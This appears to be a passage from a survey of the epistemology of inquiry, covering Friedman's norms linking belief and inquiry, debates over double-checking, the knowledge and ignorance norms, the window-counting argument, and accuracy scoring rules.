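The rules also explain why "I know who did it, but I wonder who did it" sounds terrible. "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor" is just as bad, although it mentions neither knowledge nor belief. According to Friedman, the first half expresses a belief and the second half reports an attitude that conflicts with it. Reports about other people can be puzzling too. Suppose some colleagues are planning a surprise party for John, and one reports that John thinks they are all going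 home after work but is wondering where they are going after work. The others could not tell whether the surprise was safe.

Sentences like these support the ignorance norm at least as well as they support the stricter rule. In *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, written about an earlier draft, Adam Pautz (2015) observes that someone who flatly says the store is closed normally knows that it is. The ignorance norm is then enough to explain why they shouldn't go on to inquire whether it's closed.

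Friedman also argues for the rule about belief from cases where a mistake would be very harmful. A surgeon about to amputate an arm ought to check which arm it is. If she ought to inquire, and ought not to inquire and believe the answer at the same time, then she ought not to believe it yet. Many philosophers already thought people in such cases shouldn't believe the answer, and the rule would explain why. But anyone who thinks the surgeon may keep her belief while she checks can use the same case as a reason to reject the rule.

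Friedman doesn't extend her rule to confidence. Suppose someone tosses four fair coins out of sight. There are 16 possible sequences, so one's credence that the coins didn't all land heads should be 15/16, or 0.9375. It is still reasonable to wonder whether they did. With more coins, that credence gets as close to 1 as one likes. With an endless series of tosses, the chance of heads every time is at most (1/2)^n for every n, so it is 0, and Friedman thinks one could still sensibly check. She concludes that belief settles a question, but even the highest credence may not.

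### Believing something and still looking into it

Pautz offers two counterexamples to the rule about belief. Johnny believes in God because the adults around him do. He keeps his belief, relies on it and goes to church, but he also reads philosophers to find out whether God exists, because he wants to know or at least be surer. In the second example, a person believes that a friend accused of theft is innocent, but she investigates because she wants to know. Neither person seems irrational. Pautz says that, in general, it is not irrational to have one thing while looking for something better.

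Friedman answers that a fully rational person drops the belief before reopening the question. She can keep the belief while looking for evidence to convince a stubborn friend, since she isn't trying to settle the question for herself. But Johnny is trying to settle it for himself, so to obey the rule he would have to stop believing in God while he reads, and start again afterwards if the arguments hold up. It is hard to see what he would gain by this. Pautz rejects the suggestion that Johnny is merely very confident, because Johnny and everyone who knows him would say that he believes. Together with the case of the atheist Jana from the previous section, Johnny's case is good evidence that the rule about belief is too strict.

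Pautz would replace it with a rule about knowledge, but he finds a possible problem with that too. A hiker who has forgotten that she has water in her backpack isn't irrational to look for water. Likewise, someone who knows an answer without knowing that she knows it may reasonably look for the answer. So the safest version may be that one shouldn't inquire into a question if one knows that one already knows the answer. Pautz derives this from the platitude that one shouldn't try to bring about what one knows is already the case.

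### Double-checking

The most common objection to both rules is that careful people check things they already know. Friedman's *Checking Again* (2019) describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast, looks at the dial before leaving, goes back to feel whether the burner is cold, phones a neighbour and then asks a friend to look too. Each time, the person believes that the stove is off, reopens the question, does a test and again concludes that it is off. This counts as re-checking only because the person already had the answer. In Friedman's view, the re-checker suspends judgment during each test, so nobody who checks properly believes and inquires at the same time.

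Woodard argues that people can know something and rationally double-check it at the same time. She defines double-checking in a way her opponents can accept. People double-check a claim if they inquire into whether it is true, earlier had a belief or something like it about the claim, and haven't forgotten having it. If Eliza is certain that she bought cinema tickets and looks up the receipt only to calm an anxious friend, she isn't double-checking in this sense, because the question isn't open for her.

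Woodard's strongest example is Riley, who solves an equation in an algebra exam and gets x = 15. Riley is good at algebra and so knows the answer, but at the end puts 15 back into the equation to see whether it works. In another example, Carla's research team knows that blood platelets contain a certain kind of dense body, because scientists have established this with light microscopes and others have replicated the results. The team looks again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process and so would be unlikely to repeat an error made by light microscopes. Sam remembers packing a bottle of hot sauce on Monday, but he checks on Thursday so that he will stay confident until he travels on Saturday.

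These people all want something more than knowledge. They might want to be certain, to have better evidence, to guard against a new kind of error, or to know that they know. Most epistemologists accept that people can know things without any of these, since otherwise we would know very little. Woodard also points out an awkward consequence of Friedman's view. If checking requires giving up the belief, careful people lose their knowledge every time they check, while careless people keep theirs.

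One reply is that these people are asking a different question. Deming, who walks back to try a door she knows she locked, might be asking whether she knows that it is locked. Woodard answers that this confuses why someone checks with what they check. Deming may want to know that she knows, but she finds out by trying the door. The reply is even less convincing about Riley, because putting 15 into the equation directly tests whether 15 is the solution.

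But Woodard's own examples suggest that Riley is not wondering what x is. "I know that I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" is a normal thing to say. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath suspect that such sentences sound fine only because we imagine a speaker who is wavering. Woodard replies that "Although I know that the boat is seaworthy, I'd better check, just to be certain" also sounds fine, and that "although" rules out a change of mind mid-sentence. But if we replace "check" with "wonder", the oddness returns, even with "just to be sure" added.

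Woodard takes this as evidence that someone can inquire without wondering. If she is right, the ignorance norm may hold for wondering but not for checking. This wouldn't affect Willard-Kyle's version, because he uses "inquiring" to mean wondering and leaves other kinds of inquiry aside. It would refute Friedman's, because she thinks every inquirer has an interrogative attitude.

Someone who says "Jim smokes, doesn't he?" is partly asking whether Jim smokes and partly asserting that he does. According to Woodard, Jared Millson argued in 2020 that such requests for confirmation can be a way of inquiring into something one already believes. A defender of Friedman could say that the speaker has set the belief aside while she waits for the reply, but then it is strange that she expresses it as she asks.

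Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, explains how checking can make sense even if we normally reason from what we know. A person can deliberately set aside some of what she knows for an inquiry. Otherwise the inquiry would look pointless, because she could simply repeat what she knows and stop. Riley, for example, would check the answer 15 by putting it into the equation without relying on the earlier working. This keeps Friedman's idea that a check has to treat the answer as open, but it doesn't require Riley to stop believing or knowing anything.

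In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira argues that people ought to double-check when they get higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well they have handled their evidence. For example, a pilot who learns that she may be short of oxygen has reason to distrust her arithmetic. Palmira uses this duty, together with a principle linking rational inquiry to keeping a belief, to explain why the pilot shouldn't simply go on believing her answer. So some connection between inquiring and giving up belief may be worth keeping, even if it doesn't hold for every check.

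Friedman accepts that some re-checking is good practice, but she thinks that checking the stove again and again is epistemically wrong in some way, even when each test adds evidence. Her picture of the cycle suggests that the fault may be that the person keeps moving between belief and suspended judgment while the evidence only gets stronger. Evidence that was good enough for belief before the last check can hardly require suspending judgment now. Woodard can't give this explanation, because on her view the person never had to stop believing. She would have to say that the later checks bring too little improvement to be worth the trouble, which sounds like a practical fault.

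### Wondering about what one has forgotten

Avery Archer argued in 2018 that Friedman's own premises count against the ignorance norm, because they show that wondering has functions other than taking a person from ignorance to knowledge. In the example of the forgotten keys, wondering where they are may be what reminds Nora that she put them in her tennis bag.

In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Arianna Falbo adapts an analogy of Archer's. Lucas promised to pick Filip up at the airport but forgot because he was playing video games. He shouldn't have broken his promise, but now that he has, he ought to apologise. Apologising isn't wrong just because it is needed only when something has gone wrong. Similarly, it would be better if Nora hadn't forgotten where her keys are, but now that she has, she ought to wonder where they are.

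How serious a problem this is depends on the scope of the "ought". Friedman wrote in 2017 that if one knows the answer, one ought not to be inquiring. Nora knows the answer, so on this wording she ought to stop, which is bad advice. The wide-scope version rules out only the combination of knowing and wondering, which Nora can end by wondering until she remembers. But then the fault is in her memory, and there is nothing she should do differently.

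### Improvement in place of ignorance

Falbo proposes a more permissive rule: one may not inquire into a question if it is rational to be sure that inquiring won't improve one's epistemic standing on it. Improvement can mean learning the answer, becoming more certain of it, understanding it better, clearing up a confusion or finding out that the question rests on a mistake. The rule builds on the view that inquiry aims at a better epistemic standing on a question. Archer (2021) also defends this view in *The Aim of Inquiry*, and rejects the view that inquiry aims specifically at knowledge or justified belief.

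This rule allows Riley, Carla and Johnny to inquire, since each of them has something to gain. It also allows many inquiries that have no chance of success. In Falbo's example, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell gave up smoking. He never did, so her question has no true answer. If she has strong but misleading evidence that he quit, she can't rationally be sure that she will gain nothing by inquiring, and she may lose a false belief. If she has overwhelming evidence that he never quit, she probably shouldn't ask.

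Falbo calls the rule modest, and it states only one necessary condition for permissible inquiry. It will rarely rule out another check by the person who keeps checking the stove, because one more check might always add something. Anyone who agrees with Friedman that this person is making an epistemic mistake will need another rule as well.

### Knowing that there is an answer

Willard-Kyle accepts the ignorance norm and adds the knowledge norm, on which one ought to inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. A direct answer is one that doesn't reject the question's presuppositions. Gertrude's inquiry violates the knowledge norm however good her evidence was.

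In one of his arguments, Willard-Kyle supposes that you have no idea how the sizes of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars compare, and you ask yourself whether Earth or Mars is the largest of the four. There is something wrong with asking this, because for all you know the largest is Venus. Yet the question has a true answer, since Earth is in fact the largest. He concludes that the fault must be that you didn't know the question had a true answer.

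Willard-Kyle finds the same fault in conversation. Jacki asks Dan why he ate all the ice cream, and Dan asks what makes her think he did. If she says she doesn't know whether he ate it but still wants to know why he did, the conversation breaks down. Willard-Kyle also notices that people can show off by asking questions. A tourist who asks whether the guide means Grover Cleveland's first term or his second, non-consecutive one shows everyone that he knows there were two. This second argument is weaker because it concerns what people communicate by asking a question aloud, and someone wondering in private isn't communicating with anyone.

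Falbo replies with cases in which people seem right to ask without this knowledge. In one, Leslie, who is allergic to kombucha, hears from a reliable friend that Victoria is brewing some in her room. The room smells of vinegar, so Leslie asks Victoria why she is brewing it. Victoria isn't, and the smell comes from cleaning up spilled wine. A defender of the knowledge norm can say that Leslie broke the rule but has an excuse, because she reasonably thought she knew. Falbo answers that Leslie did what she should have done, so there is nothing to excuse.

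Her harder case is Tyra, who sees finger-sized bruises on her best friend Lucinda's arms and asks, "How long has he been doing this to you?" Tyra strongly suspects Lucinda's boyfriend but knows that she doesn't know, so the excuse that worked for Leslie doesn't work for her. She words the question this way because a blunter one would make Lucinda close up. Falbo thinks that Tyra can be tactful and also want to know how long the abuse has gone on. One could say instead that Tyra is really wondering whether it is happening, and that her wording is only tact. Falbo's view seems right, though Tyra's wish to know how long depends on a suspicion that she hasn't yet confirmed.

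Willard-Kyle grants that questions with false presuppositions can lead to discoveries. He treats them as useful mistakes that we try to avoid and that we drop or revise once we notice them. He would also accept a similar but weaker requirement, such as having good reason to believe that there is a true answer. Leslie would meet that requirement and Tyra might, so his view is much closer to Falbo's than the wording of their rules suggests.

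### Certain and uncertain believers

Under Friedman's rule, a believer who is certain of the answer to every question may not inquire into anything unless it first gives up a belief, whether that belief is true or false. The ignorance norm permits it to inquire into any question where its certainty falls short of knowledge, but it would not know which questions those are. Only the ignorance norm stops it from inquiring into what it knows. Willard-Kyle's knowledge norm alone would not, since anyone who knows an answer is in a position to know that there is one.

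Falbo's rule forbids the system to inquire into a question if it is rationally certain that inquiring wouldn't improve its position. If its certainty is unfounded, the rule allows it to inquire, and it probably should.

The being described in the earlier sections has accurate credences but is certain of very little. It doesn't know where Nora's keys are, so the ignorance norm allows it to inquire. Friedman's rule also allows it to inquire, even if its credence that the keys are in the drawer rises to 0.99, unless such a high credence amounts to belief. Falbo's rule allows the inquiry too, because looking in the drawer would be informative.

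The knowledge norm is the hardest for the being to meet, because it requires the being to know that the keys are in one of the three places. Its credences in them add up to 1, but if knowledge requires belief and the being has only credences, it knows nothing and so could never inquire properly into any question. Willard-Kyle could avoid this by requiring only good reason to believe that there is an answer, or by allowing that a high enough credence can amount to knowledge, as Woodard does for Sam.

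The four rules limit when one may inquire but never require it, so a being that never inquires can't break any of them. Friedman describes someone who has credences in the answers to a question but isn't asking it as "at rest" with respect to that question. Under these rules, the being could stay at rest about Nora's keys and everything else.

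## The conflict between norms of belief and norms of inquiry, 2020–2026

A person who has taken up a question and wants an answer ought to do what it takes to get one. Friedman argued in 2020 that this rule contradicts some of the least controversial norms of belief, and that the norms of belief should give way. Her critics mostly accept the tension but deny that it makes epistemology contradict itself.

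### Counting windows

Friedman imagines that she is in the window business and needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. In that hour she could learn a lot about what is happening around her. She could also draw conclusions from what she already knows, such as what time it is in Shanghai or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. If she saw someone walking a dog on the way there, she could infer that the person was not walking a peacock or a polar bear. She can have a few such thoughts while she counts, but too many will make her lose her place.

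To get the count right, then, she has to ignore much of her evidence. That is plainly what she should do, yet epistemologists don't normally think it could be a mistake to believe something for which one has excellent evidence. The argument that these two ideas conflict needs six premises:

1. If one wants to answer a question, one ought to take the steps necessary for answering it.
2. To answer her question in time, the woman counting windows has to concentrate, and she can't do that while forming all the other beliefs that her evidence supports.
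3. If one ought to do something, one may not do anything that makes it impossible.
4. One may always form a belief for which one has excellent evidence.
5. The instrumental principle (premise 1) and the permission to follow one's evidence (premise 4) are both epistemic norms.
6. Epistemic norms do not regularly contradict one another.

The first three premises imply that she may not form certain beliefs while she is counting, and the fourth implies that she may. The last two rule out such a contradiction, so at least one of the six must be false.

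Friedman uses a permission in premise 4 because it is hard to deny. Some philosophers accept a stronger norm, that one ought to believe whatever one's evidence supports. That norm would make her position worse, because she would break one rule or the other whatever she did. But a critic could dismiss it as too demanding, since nobody can believe everything their evidence supports, whereas the permission doesn't require anyone to believe anything. Friedman adds a similar permission for knowledge, that one may always come to know what one is in a position to know.

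Premise 2 is true only when there is some hurry. If the count could wait until next week, the person counting could watch the street today without breaking any rule. Friedman therefore limits her argument to questions that need an answer soon, though she thinks many everyday questions do. Someone working out their share of a restaurant bill, for example, can't also follow the conversation at the next table.

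### Friedman's solution

Friedman rejects the permission in premise 4, after considering the consequences of rejecting each of the other premises. She can't accept that epistemic norms regularly contradict each other, because she doubts that such a set of rules would be a genuine kind of normativity.

Friedman also sees no way to give up the instrumental principle. One could weaken it so that the "ought" covers the whole combination, as in the wide-scope rules of the previous section. The woman could then comply either by concentrating or by no longer wanting to know how many windows there are. But she has an excellent reason to want to know, and Friedman thinks that in such a case she simply ought to concentrate. Even the weaker principle would forbid her to want the answer while forming the distracting beliefs, a combination that traditional epistemology permits.

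Most critics attack premise 5, which Friedman defends at some length. One objection is that a rule about taking means to ends must be practical. She replies that many philosophers think the norms of belief are rules about the means to truth or knowledge, and none of them concludes that these norms aren't epistemic. Another objection is that epistemic norms concern only how belief fits the evidence. But norms against being closed-minded or incurious are usually thought to be epistemic, even though closed-minded people can know things.

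If the permission is given up, people may still believe what their evidence supports in some cases, but not in all, and coming to know something can be an epistemic mistake. Friedman suggests that the revised norms would permit a person to follow her evidence when doing so serves her inquiries in the right way. This is part of her larger claim that "epistemic" and "zetetic" are two names for a single set of norms. Critics call the move to an epistemology based on inquiry the "zetetic turn", though some writers use the phrase for any increase of interest in inquiry.

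Friedman admits that her solution has drawbacks. Suppose that instead of working out your share of the bill, you listen to the next table and hear that one of the diners had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. You now know this, but on Friedman's view you weren't permitted to form the belief. At least one of two natural assumptions must then be false: that a person is justified in believing whatever she knows, or that she was permitted to form any belief that is justified.

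### Forming a belief and having one

In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad thinks Friedman's argument doesn't justify her solution, which would overturn decades of work on belief. Much of that work belongs to evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. Richard Feldman, one of its main defenders, wrote in 2000 that evidentialism doesn't address how to conduct inquiry over time. It concerns which beliefs one may have, whereas Premise 4 concerns which beliefs one may form, and forming a belief often takes time and attention that one should be using for something else.

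Thorstad discusses Friedman's example of Holmes, a detective and amateur ornithologist, who is interviewing a witness to a murder when he notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. If he watches the bird and stops listening, he inquires badly, but he may form a reasonable belief about the bird. We can criticise his inquiry and approve of his belief without contradiction, because they are two different things.

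Philosophers already make the same distinction about decisions. Mudge sees a child drowning in a lake and tosses a coin to decide whether to help. It lands heads, so she saves the child. She ought to have intended to save the child, but ought not to have decided by tossing a coin. Now suppose a lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a current and immediately goes for the nearest. A longer look would have shown her that someone else needed help first, so her intention is wrong. But she was right to decide quickly, because people could drown while she deliberated. Thorstad concludes that we should accept that good processes can have bad results, and vice versa.

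Thorstad and Friedman both reject premise 4 as it stands, but they disagree about whether epistemologists were ever committed to it. Thorstad thinks epistemologists meant only that people are permitted to have well-supported beliefs, and he accepts that claim.

Friedman had considered such a distinction and replied that the two sorts of norm can't be wholly independent, since the best explanation of why someone ought to form a belief is presumably that she ought to have it. She also finds it uncomfortable to say that Holmes is permitted to have a belief that he isn't permitted to acquire. The comparison with Mudge doesn't entirely remove this discomfort, because Mudge could have reached the same intention in a better way, whereas Holmes has no acceptable way to study the bird while the witness is talking. But the combination is fairly common outside epistemology, as when a person is permitted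 to keep a coat even though she should have been at work when she bought it.

In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, Falbo (2023) raises a more serious objection, doubting that norms of inquiry apply only to activities. If a belief would interfere with someone's inquiry, a norm of inquiry might forbid it even though her evidence supports it. The same belief would then be both permitted and forbidden. In Falbo's version of the window case, Darius is counting the windows of the CN Tower in Toronto when he notices a pink smudge and comes to believe that it is old chewing gum. This example doesn't illustrate the objection well, because Darius loses count when he notices the smudge, and the belief needn't distract him once he has it.

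Another case that Thorstad takes from Friedman supports Falbo better. The head of a research laboratory is rude to her staff, who make it clear that they don't love her. If she came to believe this, she would be too upset to work well, and many important questions would go unanswered. Here the damage would come from having the belief. Thorstad says that if she avoids the evidence and gets herself to believe that she is loved, her strategy may be rational but her belief is not. That is plausible, but it assumes that beliefs themselves should never be judged by their usefulness to inquiry, which Falbo has questioned.

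Cao proposed in 2026 that there are two sets of norms for belief. If so, the laboratory head's belief could satisfy one set and violate the other, much as a move in a game can be legal but unkind. This removes the formal contradiction, but if both sets are epistemic, the laboratory head may still want to know which to follow.

### Whether the instrumental principle is epistemic

Falbo's own solution is to deny premise 5. In her view, the instrumental principle is practical, like any other rule about taking means to ends, and it doesn't become epistemic just because the end is knowledge. Charlie has a reason to go to the grocery store because he wants to cook a gourmet dinner, and Lee has a reason to water her plants because she wants a lush vegetable garden. Both are doing what will get them what they want, and nobody thinks that Charlie's shopping falls under a special gastronomic kind of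 normativity or Lee's watering under a horticultural kind.

Falbo adds Sophie Horowitz's objection that if every useful step in an inquiry is an epistemic matter, there are epistemic reasons to eat sandwiches, since people inquire better when they aren't hungry. Christoph Kelp's view that inquiry by its nature has an aim might limit which steps count as epistemic, but Falbo thinks Kelp's reasoning would also give baseball and Pokémon their own kinds of normativity.

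If the principle is practical, the window case is a familiar kind of conflict between practical and epistemic reasons. In an example of Robert Nozick's, a mother hears courtroom evidence that convinces everyone else that her son has committed a grave crime. Her evidence supports believing that he did it, but the belief would make her miserable. Philosophers have long discussed such conflicts without concluding that the norms of belief need revision.

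Flamini, in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, reaches a similar conclusion but first questions premise 1. He thinks Friedman's principle misdescribes why we should take steps to answer our questions. In his view, all our reasons for doing so are instrumental and can derive from epistemic ends, practical ends or both, but duties to inquire are only practical. The woman outside Grand Central may therefore have an epistemic reason to concentrate, but any duty to do so would be practical. A practical duty can conflict with an epistemic permission without any contradiction within epistemology.

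This view is closer to Friedman's than Falbo's is, and it raises the question of why epistemic reasons to inquire never amount to an epistemic duty. One possible answer is that there is always more to find out than anyone has time for, so whether a person must look into one question rather than another depends on how much the answer matters to her or others. That is usually a practical question.

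Friedman's reply to those who call the principle practical is that their view gives practical norms a great deal of influence over what we should believe, since these norms would regularly forbid us to form beliefs that epistemic norms permit. That is true but not very alarming, because practical considerations also determine whether a person spends the evening reading about Roman history or sleeping, and so which beliefs she will have in the morning. Evidentialists can accept this as long as practical considerations don't determine which of those beliefs are reasonable.

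### Useful beliefs and idle ones

If epistemic norms exist to serve our inquiries, they should favor beliefs that help us answer our questions. Falbo tests this with the case of Enzo, an obnoxious and inconsiderate scientist who has overwhelming evidence that his colleagues dislike him. Worries about being disliked have ruined his work before, so through wishful thinking he comes to believe that everyone in the laboratory finds him the friendliest person there. The belief gives him confidence, and his research goes well. It is clearly irrational, but anyone who bases epistemology on inquiry seems to have to approve of it.

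One could reply that the belief will harm Enzo's other inquiries, for example into why his relationships never last, but perhaps he has no interest in that question. One could also reply that everyone who inquires has a general goal of believing what is true. Even if Enzo has this goal, the false belief may help him with it, since it is one error that leads to many discoveries. Friedman already allows a person to pass up true beliefs about the street to learn about the windows, so she can't say that every truth counts equally.

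Kelp's better reply is that a justified belief must come from an ability to gain knowledge, and wishful thinking is not such an ability. Falbo agrees that this gives the right result for Enzo. But on this view, whether a belief is justified does not depend on whether it helps anyone with the questions they are asking. In this respect the view is close to older theories on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and it no longer gives a reason to reject the permission in premise 4.

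Friedman might instead keep a rule against believing things without good evidence, a possibility she raises and doesn't rule out. But on her view, such a rule would have to be justified by what it does for inquiry, and Enzo inquires better by breaking it. She could say that following the rule helps most people most of the time. That would explain why it is a good rule to have, but not why Enzo's belief is irrational in the one case where the rule hinders his inquiry.

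Falbo pairs Enzo with Giada, who is reading under a tree when she looks up and comes to believe that a bird has just flown by. She had no question about birds and never will have one. Her belief is rational, but it doesn't serve any inquiry. Christopher Hookway suggested that beliefs like this matter because they might be useful in later inquiries, one's own or other people's. Giada may have no reason to expect that, and it would be strange if her belief became less rational when she realised she would never use it. Falbo holds that the belief is rational simply because it fits Giada's evidence.

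This case is less damaging than Enzo's, because Friedman never said that one may form only useful beliefs. Giada isn't neglecting anything by looking up. But Friedman does want epistemic norms to be based on inquiry, and it is hard to see what inquiry contributes to the explanation here.

### Zetetic encroachment

Epistemologists have long debated pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical matters can affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. On a common version, a person needs more evidence for a belief when acting on it would do more harm if it were false. Zetetic encroachment is the related view that a question's interest or importance can be an epistemic reason not to believe something yet. Friedman's solution to the window case commits her to a version of this view, since she thinks that one pressing question can make it an epistemic mistake to form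 a belief about another question. Thorstad reports that she had also proposed in 2018 that people should not form beliefs that would serve none of their interests or desires.

Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, presents Friedman's argument as a dilemma: we must either revise the norms of belief or explain what is wrong with the idea that epistemic norms are norms of inquiry. He chooses the second option and so, like Falbo, denies premise 5. He argues that the revision would be larger than Friedman realised.

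He compares two people who check when a film is showing. Erika is out for a walk with nothing else to do. She remembers that the local cinema is showing her favourite film again, looks at the cinema's reliable website on her phone and comes to believe that there is a showing at 8 p.m. Eric, an estate agent, does exactly the same thing five minutes before clients arrive at a house he is supposed to be inspecting for problems. By the time he has his answer, the clients are at the door and he hasn't checked the bathroom.

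Eric shouldn't have looked up the film. If the instrumental principle is an epistemic norm, his belief about the film was epistemically impermissible, although Erika had the same evidence and her belief was fine. Domínguez finds this much harder to accept than ordinary pragmatic encroachment, where the stakes are the consequences of acting on the belief if it is false. Eric's belief has nothing to do with the bathroom, and no amount of evidence about the film could make it permissible. The verdict is also unstable, because it would change if the clients called to cancel.

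Friedman can reply that Eric and Erika do differ epistemically, because they have different questions open and Eric's is more urgent. Domínguez answers that one question is nearly always more urgent than another for practical reasons. He accepts that people sometimes put a question first out of pure curiosity, but he thinks this is rare and that choosing a life of contemplation is itself a practical choice. That last point doesn't settle the matter, because someone may become a physicist for practical reasons and still rank her questions by how much their answers would explain. Domínguez's answer still holds for Eric, though, because the urgency of his inspection comes entirely from his job.

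Domínguez points out that Friedman can't defend Eric by saying that reaching for his phone showed he now cared more about the film than about his question about the house. If every shift of attention revealed a change in what a person most wants to know, nobody could ever be wrongly distracted, and the woman counting windows could watch the street as much as she liked without breaking any rule.

His other case is about passing information on. Marcus should be at home working on a school assignment due tomorrow, but he is sitting on a bench when he sees a man run down the street and into number 12. Two police officers arrive in pursuit of a pickpocket, and Marcus tells them where the man went. Surely they may believe him if he seems honest and had a clear view. But on Friedman's view, Marcus wasn't permitted to form that belief himself, and it is odd that the police may adopt it from him.

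A defender of Friedman could say that Marcus's belief is still knowledge, and that knowledge is all he needs in order to tell the police. Domínguez replies that the defender would then have to explain why people may pass on what they weren't epistemically permitted to learn. This is easy to explain with Thorstad's distinction, since Marcus was wrong to sit there watching but there is nothing wrong with his belief, and much harder if the fault in his watching was an epistemic fault in forming the belief.

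### Duties to inquire and reasons to stop believing

Michele Palmira defends a duty to double-check that makes belief depend on inquiry in another way. Suppose you and your friend Frankie, who is just as good at arithmetic, split a restaurant bill equally and each work out the share. You get $32 and Frankie gets $37. Palmira holds that you now ought to check. If you ought to check, you ought not to treat the question as settled, so you are no longer permitted to believe that the answer is $32.

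Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that this explanation is backwards. Suppose a fire breaks out just after Frankie disagrees with you. Everyone escapes, but the restaurant and the bill burn, and nobody will ever have to pay. You now have no duty to check your arithmetic, but it still seems unreasonable to go on believing that your share was $32. So the duty to check can't be what made the belief unreasonable. The disagreement did that, and if you had still needed to pay, losing your belief would have given you a reason to check.

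Palmira has some evidence that the duty is epistemic. If Frankie insists on $37 and refuses to recheck his arithmetic, we would call him dogmatic and trust him less. Falbo describes a dinner with a billionaire, Taylor, where you have offered to pay the tip. You calculate $87 and Taylor calculates $91. Taylor then says that she isn't sure and it doesn't matter, and she pays for everything. Neither of you checks, and it would be absurd to call her irrational for not checking. We object to Frankie because he keeps his belief, and he could answer the criticism by giving it up.

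Falbo concludes from cases like these that epistemic norms never require anyone to inquire, or to perform any action at all. The cases are persuasive about disagreement, but they don't quite establish this general claim. Someone could accept all of them and still hold that there is an epistemic duty to gather evidence in other circumstances, such as before first forming an opinion. Falbo would answer, as she did about Charlie's groceries, that a duty to do something doesn't become epistemic just because its goal is knowledge. If that is right, her general claim follows, but this argument about goals supports it more than the restaurant case does.

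### How much of the conflict is left

Nobody in this debate thinks the norms of belief, as epistemologists usually state them, specify how people should inquire. Friedman, Thorstad, Falbo, Flamini and Domínguez can all agree that Holmes should listen to the witness, and that no norm about fitting beliefs to evidence explains why. They disagree about whether the norm that does explain it belongs to the same domain as the norms of belief.

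Part of that dispute is about the word "epistemic". Thorstad considers a broad use, on which a norm is epistemic if it derives from the value of goods such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. On this use, a duty to gather evidence counts as epistemic. The instrumental principle counts only partly, because it also depends on what the person wants to find out. Friedman's rule against forming beliefs that serve no interest doesn't count at all. Thorstad thinks epistemologists should study all of these norms, because together they make up good thinking. Falbo doesn't mind calling the reasons for an inquiry "epistemic" in a loose sense, and she too wants epistemologists to study them.

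Friedman's view, unlike her critics' views, implies that some well-supported beliefs are epistemic mistakes, so the dispute isn't only verbal. The critics have the better case on this point. The window argument doesn't require us to deny that well-supported beliefs are permissible, since we can distinguish having a belief from forming it, or practical norms from epistemic ones. The cases of Enzo and Eric suggest that denying this would lead to worse problems.

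In her strongest remaining argument, Friedman asks why anyone should follow epistemic norms if they aren't norms of inquiry. Domínguez takes her to hold that the norms' authority comes from our interest in answering the questions we ask. He grants that this is a serious view, and that following norms of belief requires us to do things, such as forming and dropping beliefs. But a close link between believing and inquiring doesn't make their norms a single domain. Falbo compares epistemic norms to morality, which applies to people whether or not it serves their goals. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that epistemic norms needn't be based on goals, not what they are based on instead.

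The conflict also depends on human limits. Friedman allows that a creature far better at recording and processing information could count the windows and take in everything else at the same time. The being from the earlier sections, whose credences always fit its evidence, could be such a creature. Its credences about the street would never interfere with the count. But it wouldn't be counting the windows to find out how many there are, because it doesn't want to know.

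Falbo quotes a passage in which Thomas Kelly imagines someone who believes exactly what it is rational to believe at every moment but constantly fails to do the thinking that her own goals require. She breaks the instrumental principle, while the being without goals never does, since the principle applies only to those who want an answer. The being's case is awkward for the view that epistemic norms get their authority from the questions we want to answer. On that view, no epistemic norm would have authority over the being, and it could ignore all its evidence without making an epistemic mistake.

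## What accurate belief leaves undecided, 2018–2025

A believer with no goals can't choose the wrong means to an answer, but its credences can still be better or worse. Philosophers grade credences with scoring rules, which are formulas that penalize each credence according to its distance from the truth. The most common rule, squared error (also called the Brier score), counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the credence. A credence of 0.8 gets a penalty of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false.

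Squaring the gap removes any incentive to exaggerate. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain. By her own estimate, she has a 0.8 chance of a 0.04 penalty and a 0.2 chance of a 0.64 penalty, for an average of 0.16. If she raised her credence to 1, she would get no penalty if it rained and a penalty of 1 if it didn't, for an average of 0.2.

For several claims, we add up the penalties. If Nora's keys are in the backpack, her first credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. After she finds the drawer empty, her credences are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the total falls to 0.32.

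To get these totals, we had to decide which claims to count. Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, calls the list of claims an agenda. The formula works for any agenda, whatever its claims are about. If Nora has a credence of 0.8 in a truth about the number of blades of grass on a lawn and in a truth about what is making her ill, each credence gets a penalty of 0.04.

We also can't choose an agenda by looking for the best score. If we add up the penalties, every uncertain credence makes the total worse, and someone with no opinions gets a perfect score. If we average them instead, Nora can cut her average penalty from about 0.11 to 0.0032 by adding 97 arithmetic sums that she is certain of and has right. Neither result is a good reason to think about nothing or to do arithmetic. We could give important claims more weight, but something other than accuracy would have to determine the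 weights. An earlier draft of Carr's paper, *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, makes the general point that claims left off an agenda are also true or false, so accuracy alone can't justify ignoring them.

### Accuracy as the aim of inquiry

Once Nora has a question, accuracy can help her decide how to pursue it. She now expects a total penalty of 0.62 by her own credences. Searching the drawer would lower the expected penalty to 0.24, the backpack to 0.29 and the counter to 0.38. If she could search only one place and all three searches took equally long, she should choose the drawer.

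This suggests that accuracy might explain both sets of norms. The norms of belief would require the credences with the best expected accuracy, and the norms of inquiry would require the actions that lead to such credences. Carr calls the claim about inquiry "zetetic veritism" and argues against it.

In Carr's main example, a biologist finds an isolated patch of unfamiliar plants and fungi that will change in unpredictable ways. She can watch it and stay uncertain about most of its future, or she can burn it to ash, which will remain ash. Burning it would give her more accurate beliefs about the patch, so zetetic veritism requires her to burn it. Carr thinks the norms of inquiry clearly don't require this.

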